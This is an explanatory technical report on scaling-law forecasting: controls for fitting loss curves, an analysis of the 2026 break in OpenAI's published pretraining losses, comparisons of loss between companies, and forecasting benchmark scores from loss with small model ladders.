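Some improvements help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A team that tested it only at the smaller scale would probably reject it. If the team adopted it anyway and adjusted its old forecast for a 1.1-fold efficiency gain, its predicted loss for the larger run would be about 0.02 nats too high, using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

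Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the efficiency gain from a new method as a function of compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the new method needs compute C/f(C) to reach the same loss as the old one with compute C, the gain is f(C). A method is scale-invariant if f is constant. They measured f for the change from LSTMs, an older type of language network, to transformers, using models with up to 29 million parameters. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one loss target and 29 times as efficient at a lower one.

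Most changes that developers have made to transformers since 2017 hardly affect the slope of the scaling curve. Gundlach and colleagues removed several of them together, including the newer activation functions and position encodings, and the slope barely changed. Most single changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the individual gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate tests will therefore be too optimistic even when each test is accurate.

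By one estimate, the move to transformers and the move from Kaplan's split of compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann's account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that could be reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. The gain from Hoffmann's split clearly depends on scale, since it is small within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested and several-fold at larger scales. The 88% figure is less secure because it extrapolates from very small models across many factors of ten. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another explanation for the pattern: developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up at the time.

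A forecast can still hold when a new method's advantage depends on scale. If a developer trains the entire scaling ladder with the method, and its advantage grows as a steady power law, the fitted exponent already includes that growth. The forecast becomes unreliable when the developer tests the method at a single size and applies the result to an old curve, or when the method starts to work only at sizes larger than any in the ladder.

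Comparisons between methods are the most vulnerable to extrapolation error. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) fitted curves to small runs of two competing training proposals. One proposal departed from its curve within a tenfold extrapolation and the other within a thirtyfold one. The fits predicted that the better choice would switch at 4 to 5 × 10²¹ operations, but it switched at 2 to 3 × 10²⁰. Anyone relying on the fits to plan a run between those points would have picked the worse proposal.

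Davidson's method for measuring progress also suggests a check. A company can compare its new recipe with its old one at the new, larger scale, then repeat the comparison at the old scale by training the new recipe with the old run's compute. If the gain is, say, 3.3 times in the first comparison and 2.5 times in the second, the difference shows how much of the improvement depends on scale. A forecaster can do the same between the rungs of a ladder with much less compute.

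### Data mix, tokenizer and held-out set

Developers can remove the tokenizer's effect on loss per token by reporting bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. A loss of 2.0 nats per token, with an average of 4 bytes per token, is 2.0 / (4 × ln 2), or 0.72 bits per byte. With an average of 5 bytes per token, the same 0.72 bits per byte would be a loss of 2.5 nats per token.

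The data mix has no such conversion, because the loss floor differs between kinds of text and the slope can differ too. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained matched models on six datasets, including one of pure code and several of mostly ordinary web text. Between some pairs, the part of the loss above the floor differed by a factor of about 1.7 and shrank at noticeably different rates. Even removing duplicates can matter. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the text collection The Pile followed a slightly different curve from models trained on a version without duplicates.

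#### Text that repeats

Ordinary scaling laws count every training token as new, even when it is repeated. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual correction, which replaces the token count with a smaller number of effective tokens that cannot exceed a ceiling. In the simplest version, the k-th pass over n unique tokens is worth n·δ^(k−1) fresh ones, where δ is a fitted number below 1. With an invented δ of 0.8, 16 passes over a trillion tokens are worth 4.9 trillion fresh tokens, and further passes could not raise the total above 5 trillion. A developer who entered 16 trillion into Besiroglu and colleagues' formula instead of 4.9 trillion would get a text penalty of 0.031 nats instead of 0.048.

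According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), earlier work found that about four passes over the same text are almost as good as training on fresh text, that useful gains continue until roughly 16 passes, and that they end at 40. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the loss starts to rise if a model trains on the same text too often, whereas the usual correction for repeated data predicts a plateau after the gains end.

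Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, argue that the Chinchilla formula has the wrong form for repeated text because it adds the penalties for model size and limited text separately. They propose a law that couples the two. They also lowered the loss on held-out text by hiding random parts of the input during training, so how much repetition raises the loss depends on the rest of the recipe. A ladder that uses each token once gives no information about these effects. To measure them, a developer can train the small runs on less unique text, with as many passes over it as the target run.

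Removing exact copies does not fully solve the problem of duplicated data. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) finds that two differently worded documents with the same meaning push a capable model's parameters in the same direction, so the second one teaches it little. Larger training sets also contain more such pairs. The problem is therefore weak for small models trained on small samples and grows with scale.

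#### Test text in the training set

If held-out passages also appear in the training text, the loss reflects memorization as well as prediction. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) trained models on the web dataset C4 and on two cleaned versions of it. All the models did about equally well on validation passages with no near copies elsewhere, but the model trained on the original C4 had a clearly lower perplexity on passages with near copies in the training set. If the models in a scaling ladder train on different amounts of text, they can also see different amounts of the test set, which would change the slope of the fitted curve. Measuring loss separately on copied and uncopied passages reveals the problem, and testing on private text such as OpenAI's internal code largely avoids it.

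### Carrying a forecast to new data

Loss-to-loss prediction relaxes the control on the data mix. Brandfonbrener and colleagues pair models that have the same size and token count but different training data, and relate their losses by

L₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and E₀ are the loss and floor on the old dataset, and L₁ and E₁ are those on the new one. K rescales the reducible loss, and κ (kappa) changes how fast it shrinks. Suppose E₀ = 1.8, E₁ = 1.1, K = 1.2 and κ = 0.95. A model with a loss of 2.5 on the old data would then correspond to one with a loss of 1.96 on the new data. If more compute lowered the first loss to 2.2, the second would fall to 1.60.

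They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, 528 in all, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and up to 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Values of κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, and K from 0.55 to 1.72. The curves fitted to these models held up at 20 times the compute, in a test with one larger model for each dataset.

Translating a scaling law from one dataset to another reduces the number of models that must be trained. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted a complete law to one dataset, trained only eight models on a second, and used the formula to translate the law to the second dataset. On each of the six datasets, the translated law explained between 98.6% and 99.1% of the variation in loss among all 88 models, almost as much as a law fitted to all 88. A law fitted only to those eight models explained between 45% and 97.5%.

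The approach fits the loss floors, E, so uncertainty in the floors carries over to its predictions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that bad estimates of E cause most of its failures. The approach also implies that the best model size for a given budget is the same for every dataset. This was roughly true of the six datasets they tested, but it could fail when text is repeated. All their runs used the same architecture and training set-up.

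Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on test questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially, while changing the tokenizer, the optimizer's settings or even the type of network had little effect. Training data is therefore the most important factor to hold fixed when predicting one loss from the other, whereas the curve of loss against compute depends on all four.

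### A checklist

Some faults appear only in the fit as a whole. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends leaving some scales out of the fit and then predicting them, repeating runs with different random seeds, and looking for a trend in the errors. If the errors drift steadily from small runs to large ones, the slope or floor is changing and the forecast will drift too.

| Control | Failure without it | Check |
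|---|---|---|
| Compute and parameter counting | Small models look too cheap, or mixture-of-experts models too expensive | Count the operations actually performed per token, in the same way for every run |
| Hyperparameters | Badly tuned rungs bend the curve and raise the fitted floor | Search hardest at the smallest sizes; confirm that more tries no longer lower the loss |
| Scaling of settings with width | A small model's learning rate harms or destabilises a large one | Use μP or a fitted formula, and test it on the largest rung |
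| Warmup and batch size | Small runs end during warmup or after a few hundred steps | Keep each model's best token count at least five times its warmup |
| Optimizer | The slope changes along with the height | Train every rung with the target's optimizer |
| Numerical precision | The target behaves like a smaller model | Use the target's number format on the ladder; measure the loss again after any later rounding |
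| Architecture | Different fitted floors decide the comparison | Compare near the data, and fit a shared floor |
| New methods | A gain measured at one size is wrong at another | Measure the gain at three or more sizes, with all changes combined |
| Tokenizer | Loss per token changes when predictions do not | Keep one tokenizer, or convert to bits per byte |
| Data mix | The floor and slope both move | Train about eight small models on the new mix and translate the old law |
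| Unique text | Repeated tokens count as new ones | Repeat text on the ladder as many times as in the target run |
| Held-out set | Leaked passages lower the loss | Score passages with and without near copies in the training text separately |
| The fit itself | The trend changes above the ladder | Leave out the largest rung, predict it, and compare the error with the spread between seeds |

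## Why did loss trends drawn against the calendar break in 2026?

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes a scaling law as a relationship between compute, loss, model size and data; time is not one of the variables. Extrapolating loss from release dates assumes that developers will keep raising their spending and improving their training recipes at the old pace. OpenAI's losses fell slowly from 2022 to early 2026, so extending that trend would have badly underestimated the models that followed.

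### What a trend over time assumes

A better recipe acts like extra compute. Let a stand for a recipe's efficiency, so that a recipe with a = 2 reaches the same loss as the starting recipe with half the compute. The scaling law is then

L = E + k·(a·C)^(−γ)

and the loss changes over time at the rate

dL/dt = −γ·(L − E)·(g_C + g_a)

Here g_C and g_a are the yearly growth rates of compute and efficiency in natural-log units, so tripling every year is a rate of 1.10. The slope on a calendar chart therefore depends on how much reducible loss remains, how fast compute grows and how fast recipes improve, but a scaling law gives only γ and E.

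If compute and efficiency each grow at a constant rate, the trend line should flatten, because the reducible loss, L − E, shrinks by the same fraction each year. For example, suppose the floor E is 0.5 (an invented value), the starting loss is 0.9 and the exponent is 0.16, which is typical of the Chinchilla fits. If compute triples and efficiency doubles every year, effective compute (a·C) grows sixfold and the reducible loss falls by a quarter. The loss then falls by 0.100 in the first year, 0.075 in the second and 0.056 in the third. For the loss to fall faster each year, effective compute has to grow at an increasing rate.

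### The losses OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published pretraining losses for 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5. All were measured on one fixed set of OpenAI's own code that had been held out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematics problems. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased internal model has a lower loss.

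OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to automation. It also says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

Two weeks later, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for limits on AI development. The post also compares several OpenAI models, putting GPT-4o and o1 at about 0.904, o3 at 0.902 and GPT-4.5 at 0.876, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

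The decline before 2026 was uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years later. GPT-4.5, the one clear improvement in between, was a much larger model. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, probably because they started from the same base model or very similar ones. A point on the chart can therefore mark the release of a model that improved through post-training, without a new pretraining run.

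Release dates also distort the apparent speed of progress. ChatGPT came out with GPT-3.5 in November 2022 and GPT-4 followed in March 2023, so by release date the loss fell at almost 0.3 nats a year, faster than in 2026. But GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022. If OpenAI shortened the delay between pretraining and release in 2026, the new models would be closer together on the chart, and loss would appear to fall faster than it really did.

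### METR's two-segment fit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted the released models' losses with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out the internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

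At the breakpoint, the fitted loss is about 0.87. Extending the old slope from there for nine months, to the release of GPT-6.2, gives

0.87 − 0.022 × 0.75 ≈ 0.854

GPT-6.2's actual loss is 0.093 lower. The table applies the same line to the earlier models whose losses are public.

| Model | Release | Measured loss | Old trend line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.99 | 0.941 | +0.05 |
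| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 0.934 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 0.909 | −0.005 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 0.891 | −0.015 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 0.888 | +0.014 |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 0.761 | 0.854 | −0.093 |

The line was never a close fit, since GPT-3.5 is 0.05 above it. But the gap for GPT-6.2 is almost twice as large as GPT-3.5's and about four times the next largest.

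The factor of seven is less certain than the break. A two-segment fit has four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break), and the steeper slope is estimated from the few models released in nine months. A simpler method is to compare the rates before and after GPT-4.5, which had the lowest known loss before 2026. The loss fell by 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2, about four times as fast.

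The acceleration is surprising because standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The formula for dL/dt gives a rough idea of how much would have had to change to produce it. The table below uses an exponent of 0.16 and a typical loss of 0.90 before the break and 0.815 after it. OpenAI does not know the loss floor for its test set, so the table gives results for three possible values.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute before the break | After the break |
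|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 6.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 22 times |

These figures are rough because the exponent comes from other models trained on other text, but the slow years seem at least as puzzling as the fast one. Growth of 1.2 to 1.4 times a year is very low for a company that was buying more computers and improving its training methods.

### Could the break be a measurement error?

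Some readers worried that OpenAI had not corrected for a change in tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI moved to about 200,000 with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token.

If the new tokenizer produces 3% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.938 on the new scale. The loss would then have fallen by 0.023 a year from GPT-4 to the breakpoint, instead of 0.014. This correction would not affect the fall after GPT-4o. A tokenizer change could explain the whole miss for GPT-6.2 only if OpenAI had switched in 2026 to a tokenizer that splits its code into about 12% more tokens, the opposite of the earlier change.

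The philosopher Toby Ord raised the broader concern that the curve's shape might be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the shape. If the loss varies by about 2 nats from token to token, the average over 100,000 independent tokens would be accurate to about 0.006 nats. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, but even if the set were worth only 10,000 independent tokens, the error would be about 0.02 nats. Every model is also tested on the same text, so the effect of an unusually easy or hard passage partly cancels when models are compared.

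A systematic error is a more serious possibility. OpenAI says it relies on this set more than any other to judge its pretraining, so its researchers have probably kept many changes because they lowered the loss on it. Some of those changes may help less on other text. This problem is worse with a small set and grows as researchers run more experiments.

The training mix matters too, because a model trained on more code will usually predict OpenAI's code better, even if it improves little on other subjects. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to train on. The age of the test code could also favour recent models, because older ones may never have seen the libraries and conventions used in it. Both effects would make models better at predicting code, but they would exaggerate the progress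 in pretraining as a whole.

### Several years of gains arriving together

*gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on METR's analysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, offers the best-developed alternative to a sudden change of pace. It argues that information already public explains most of the jump. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint.

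On this account, research continued during the slow years, but its benefits did not reach a released model. Once OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements together. It also had much more hardware than its recent pretraining runs had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. The comment puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is plausible because outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, and the runs may have overlapped.

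The comment presents this as the default hypothesis, though not as a certainty, and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's statements are consistent with it. The company credits long-term investment for the acceleration, and its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the product of years of research and big bets in pretraining and other areas.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average. With the three floors in the table above, effective compute had to grow by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.2 a year to produce that drop. This is also consistent with OpenAI improving its methods and hardware fairly steadily and releasing the results unevenly. Progress could still have accelerated in the last few models without showing in the average, which includes the slow years before them.

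### More compute and better methods

A comment written before 2026 under the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that training compute would keep growing at its recent rate until 2026, when AI companies would complete their first one-gigawatt data-centre campuses, such as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

Compute alone is a poor explanation for the size of the fall, as a rough calculation from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 shows. OpenAI's naming convention implies that GPT-4.5 is about ten times GPT-4's scale, yet its loss was only 0.034 lower. If a power law with no floor connects the two models, reaching GPT-6.2's loss of 0.761 would take about 5,000 times GPT-4.5's compute. If the power law instead has a floor and an exponent of 0.16, the floor is 0.80, so no amount of compute would reach 0.761.

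These numbers are uncertain. If GPT-4's loss needed the 3% tokenizer correction, the estimate without a floor would drop from 5,000 times to about 110. GPT-4.5 may also have performed worse than it should have for its compute. But either GPT-4.5 was an inefficient run or OpenAI's recipe and data improved a great deal afterwards, and a forecaster who knew only the size of OpenAI's new computers would have missed it in either case.

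Anthropic's disclosure also suggests that factors other than raw compute matter. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations for training, and many used far less. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ in 2024. Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions, however, and its hardware and plans may differ from OpenAI's.

Public recipes give some idea of how quickly methods improve. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a representative open recipe and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, with up to 10¹⁹ operations. At the largest budget, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year. That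 is faster than the growth in effective compute that OpenAI's slow years imply, even before adding new hardware.

The comparison is loose, because Patel and Han worked at small scale and measured efficiency by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not use loss on a fixed text because their models had trained on different data. OpenAI's record has the same weakness, since the company presumably changed its training data several times between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2. Better data can lower the loss on a test set by teaching the model more in general or by making its training text more like the test.

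### Help from AI

AI systems may also have improved the recipe faster than people alone would have. The strongest evidence of this comes from another company, Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%.

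This estimate does not apply directly to OpenAI's losses. METR measured progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score reflects post-training, so a company can raise its ECI without lowering its pretraining loss. METR also reports that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's account gives automation a smaller role, and the timing supports this for the start of the acceleration. A model released in early 2026 depended on research from 2025 and before, when AI systems were less able to contribute. But OpenAI says that AI did help to design the most recent models, and thinks that AI could produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. Saved-up research could therefore explain the break in February, and AI assistance could explain a growing share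 of the acceleration since then.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which is the simplest addition. If all the models lay on one smooth curve, more compute would explain the acceleration. If the 2026 models lay well below a curve through the earlier ones, the training recipe or the data must have changed. Testing other explanations would require other data.

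| Explanation | Expected result if it is right | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer change | The break shrinks when loss is in bits per byte | Total loss and length of the test text in bytes, for each tokenizer |
| Small or unrepresentative test set | The break shrinks on other text | Loss on several private sets, including prose |
| Saved-up gains | Loss falls more evenly by date of discovery, and the steep stretch ends | Dates and compute of every large run, including failed and cancelled ones |
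| More compute | One curve of loss against compute fits all the models | Training compute for each model |
| Better methods or data | The new recipe wins at the old compute budget | Old and new recipes trained at two or more scales |
| AI assistance | Changes proposed by AI supply a growing share of the gains | The measured benefit of each change and a record of who proposed it |

Little of this is likely to be published soon. METR saw confidential evidence for its study of Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The information needed to explain a loss curve would also help a competitor reproduce it.

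The next few models will provide some evidence about the cause. If the steep fall came from a backlog of improvements, the backlog will run out and the loss should soon return to a slower decline. If it came from AI assistance, the slope is more likely to stay steep or get steeper. The difference is large even in a short forecast. OpenAI expects further new capabilities to appear at losses of around 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2's 0.761, the loss would reach 0.70 in about April 2027 at the slope since February, about May 2028 at the average slope since GPT-4, and about August 2029 at the slope before February.

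The internal model offers an early hint, since its loss is below GPT-6.2's. But OpenAI plotted it by evaluation date and the other models by release date, so its date doesn't include the usual delay before release. Comparing it directly with them would overstate the pace of improvement.

### Comparing losses between companies

Microsoft soon published a loss that could be compared directly with OpenAI's, because its model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's and both companies measured loss on the same text. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. IT之家, in *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*, reports that this is close to the loss of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026.

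MAI-2 Base has a lower loss than any OpenAI model whose 2025 figure is public, and Microsoft's researchers had probably not spent years choosing recipes by their score on OpenAI's code. The low losses of 2026 are therefore less likely to come only from over-tuning to that one small test set. Both companies may still have gained by training on more code.

How far Microsoft trails the frontier in time depends on which trend is used. Its loss is 0.058 above GPT-6.2's. OpenAI's models improve by that much in about four and a half months at the slope since February, but would have needed more than two and a half years at the earlier slope. The break therefore affects calendar-time comparisons between companies as much as it affects forecasts.

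Most companies use their own tokenizers, so they would have to report bits per byte, as Suleyman suggests. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 4,000 bytes of code. The first company's tokenizer splits the code into 1,000 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token, for a total of 800 nats. The second company's tokenizer produces 1,150 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.72, for a total of 828. The second model has the lower loss per token, but it predicted the code less well, with 0.299 bits per byte against 0.289.

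Losses in the same unit still aren't comparable if companies measure them on different text. Kaplan's curve for Anthropic and Pachocki's for OpenAI therefore cannot show which company has the better base model, and even their slopes are hard to compare, because loss shrinks at different rates on different kinds of text. Suleyman described Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set as a special case and called for other sets that more companies could use. A public set could end up in training data, but the owner of a private one may have an advantage, because its models could be better suited to its own style of code.

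OpenAI and Anthropic could each measure the same dozen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on their private test sets. Outsiders could then fit a conversion between losses on the two sets, much as Brandfonbrener and colleagues did between public datasets. Neither company would have to reveal any test text. The conversion would be least reliable below the loss of the best open model, which is where the losses of frontier models fall.

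## How is a benchmark score forecast from loss?

Loss does not show which tasks a model will be able to do, so forecasters often convert it into a benchmark score. They usually forecast a loss from the planned model's size and amount of training text, then use a second fitted curve to turn that loss into a score. The method needs benchmark scores that vary regularly with loss, and many do not. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found a close linear fit in only 39% of the cases they analysed.

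### The two fitted curves

The first step is the usual forecast from a ladder, with the Chinchilla formula fitted to its final losses.

The second step needs only pairs of losses and scores, so it can also use checkpoints saved during each run. A ladder of 16 models can supply over a thousand pairs. The most common choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = b − a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

At very high loss, accuracy is close to b − a, which should be about what guessing would give. At very low loss, it approaches b, usually near 100%. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between these two values, and k sets how steeply accuracy changes there.

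Other forecasters predict the error rate, the share of wrong answers:

Err(L) = ε − m·e^(−sL)

Perplexity is e^L, so this is a power law in perplexity, with ε as the error rate at very high loss. A simple case shows why the shape is plausible. Suppose a model solves a task only if it produces ℓ particular tokens, and it gives each a probability of about e^(−L). Its chance of getting them all right is e^(−ℓL), so its error rate is 1 − e^(−ℓL). With five tokens, the success rate is 8% at a loss of 0.5, 22% at 0.3, and 61% at 0.1. For other tasks, forecasters fit ε, m and s to the data.

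Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, published constants for both steps on eight benchmarks. For MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects with four possible answers each, they are

L(N, D) = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

Acc(L) = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

Here L is the model's loss on the text of the correct answers.

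| Parameters and training tokens | Loss from the first curve | Accuracy from the second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 190 million and 3.8 billion | 1.43 | 27% |
| 1.3 billion and 256 billion | 0.94 | 39% |
| 6.9 billion and 3.95 trillion | 0.75 | 52% |
| 13.2 billion and 5 trillion | 0.72 | 54% |

The first two models are the smallest and largest runs in the ladder, and the other two are the targets. The targets actually scored about 49% and 51.5%. The original forecasts were within 0.6 and 0.3 points of those scores, so most of the gap between the forecasts here and the actual scores comes from rounding in the printed constants.

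The floor in the first curve also limits the score. At the floor loss of 0.45, the second curve gives an accuracy of about 77%, so by this fit the recipe could not exceed that at any scale. This ceiling is as uncertain as the floor. An error in the loss changes the forecast more where the second curve is steeper. Near the targets, an error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the MMLU forecast by 0.8 points. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the same error can shift the forecast by up to 2.3 points.

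### Which loss to use as the link

The intermediate loss can be the loss on general text or on the benchmark's own answers. General text loss averages over a lot of material unrelated to the questions, and two models with the same average can differ in what they predict well. Loss on the correct answers is closer to what the benchmark measures, especially in ranked classification, the format Bhagia and colleagues used. In this format, the tester computes the model's loss on the text of each possible answer, without showing it a list of options, and counts the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Bhagia and colleagues divided the loss on each answer by the answer's length in bytes, which reduces the effect of the tokenizer.

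Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that loss on a benchmark's text follows a shifted power law in training loss, the same kind of curve that relates losses on two training datasets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that such curves hold even on benchmarks where a model never reaches high accuracy, though the fit is sometimes poor for models with high loss. A team can therefore convert a forecast of training loss into one of answer loss by fitting another curve, which it would need to refit after changing the training data.

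Answer loss covers only the right answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the model's loss on the wrong answers. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.80 per byte on the right answer to a question and 0.90 on the wrong one, so it answers correctly. If further training lowers these losses to 0.70 and 0.65, the model picks the wrong answer even though its answer loss has improved. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability that models give to incorrect choices as the reason that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast.

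Bhagia and colleagues tried a third kind of loss, which measures how much probability the right answer gets when the model must divide its probability among the listed answers. When they used the targets' true losses, it predicted scores slightly better than answer loss did, with an average error of 2.75% against 3.6%. But its values fall in a very narrow range. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy. Small errors in forecasting this loss therefore become larger errors in the score, and the full forecasts were worse than with answer loss.

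### A small ladder for two large models

Bhagia and colleagues forecast the scores of two models from OLMo 2, an open model family. The smaller has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 3.95 trillion tokens, and the larger has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. Both are heavily over-trained, with about 570 and 380 tokens per parameter.

The ladder had 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The team trained one model of each size at each of 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Every model used the same data mix and architecture as the targets. The team set learning rates, batch sizes and warmups with the method of Porian and colleagues, and matched the learning-rate schedule to each run's length.

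OLMo's developers had planned to train the 7-billion-parameter model, one of the targets, on 5 trillion tokens but stopped at 3.9 trillion, before the learning rate had come down. Bhagia and colleagues trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate, to match the fully annealed ladder models.

The whole ladder used 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, which is 3.2% of the compute for the smaller target, 1.3% for the larger one and just under 1% for the two combined.

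For the first curve, the team averaged each model's loss over its last five checkpoints. For the second, it used about 1,400 checkpoints, smoothing their losses and scores and dropping the first 10% of each run. It also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the fit sensible on noisy benchmarks.

The table gives the errors in percentage points of accuracy, using either answer loss or loss on C4, a collection of web text.

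| Benchmark | Questions | 7B, answer loss | 7B, web text loss | 13B, answer loss | 13B, web text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
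| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Average | | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

Answer loss gave the better forecast in 10 of the 16 cases, but web text loss had the lower average error. Answer loss has the higher average because of the two ARC benchmarks, which consist of school science questions. Without them, answer loss has an average error of 2.0 points on both targets, against 2.4 and 3.9 for web text loss. Bhagia and colleagues recommend answer loss because it did better on the two largest benchmarks, and because web text may be a poor guide to tasks in other domains. Their results support using answer loss by default, but do not establish which loss is better for any particular benchmark.

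With 1,172 questions, the sampling error in a score is about 1.4 points, much less than 10, so chance in the choice of questions cannot explain the ARC errors. Each step contributed roughly half of the ARC-Challenge error. The first curve overestimated the 7-billion-parameter model's answer loss by 7%, and the second gave too low a score even when given the true loss.

The fitted constants suggest a possible cause of the first error. For ARC-Challenge, the size exponent α is 0.79, far above the 0.23 for MMLU. With an exponent that large, the size penalty almost vanishes by 1.3 billion parameters, so a larger model gains little under the fitted law. A simpler law in compute alone, with three constants instead of five, cut the loss error from 7.0% to 2.4% on ARC-Challenge and from 13.3% to 5.3% on ARC-Easy, but it increased the error on MMLU. A large exponent is at most a warning sign, since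 OpenBookQA has an exponent of 0.69 and a loss error of only about 1%.

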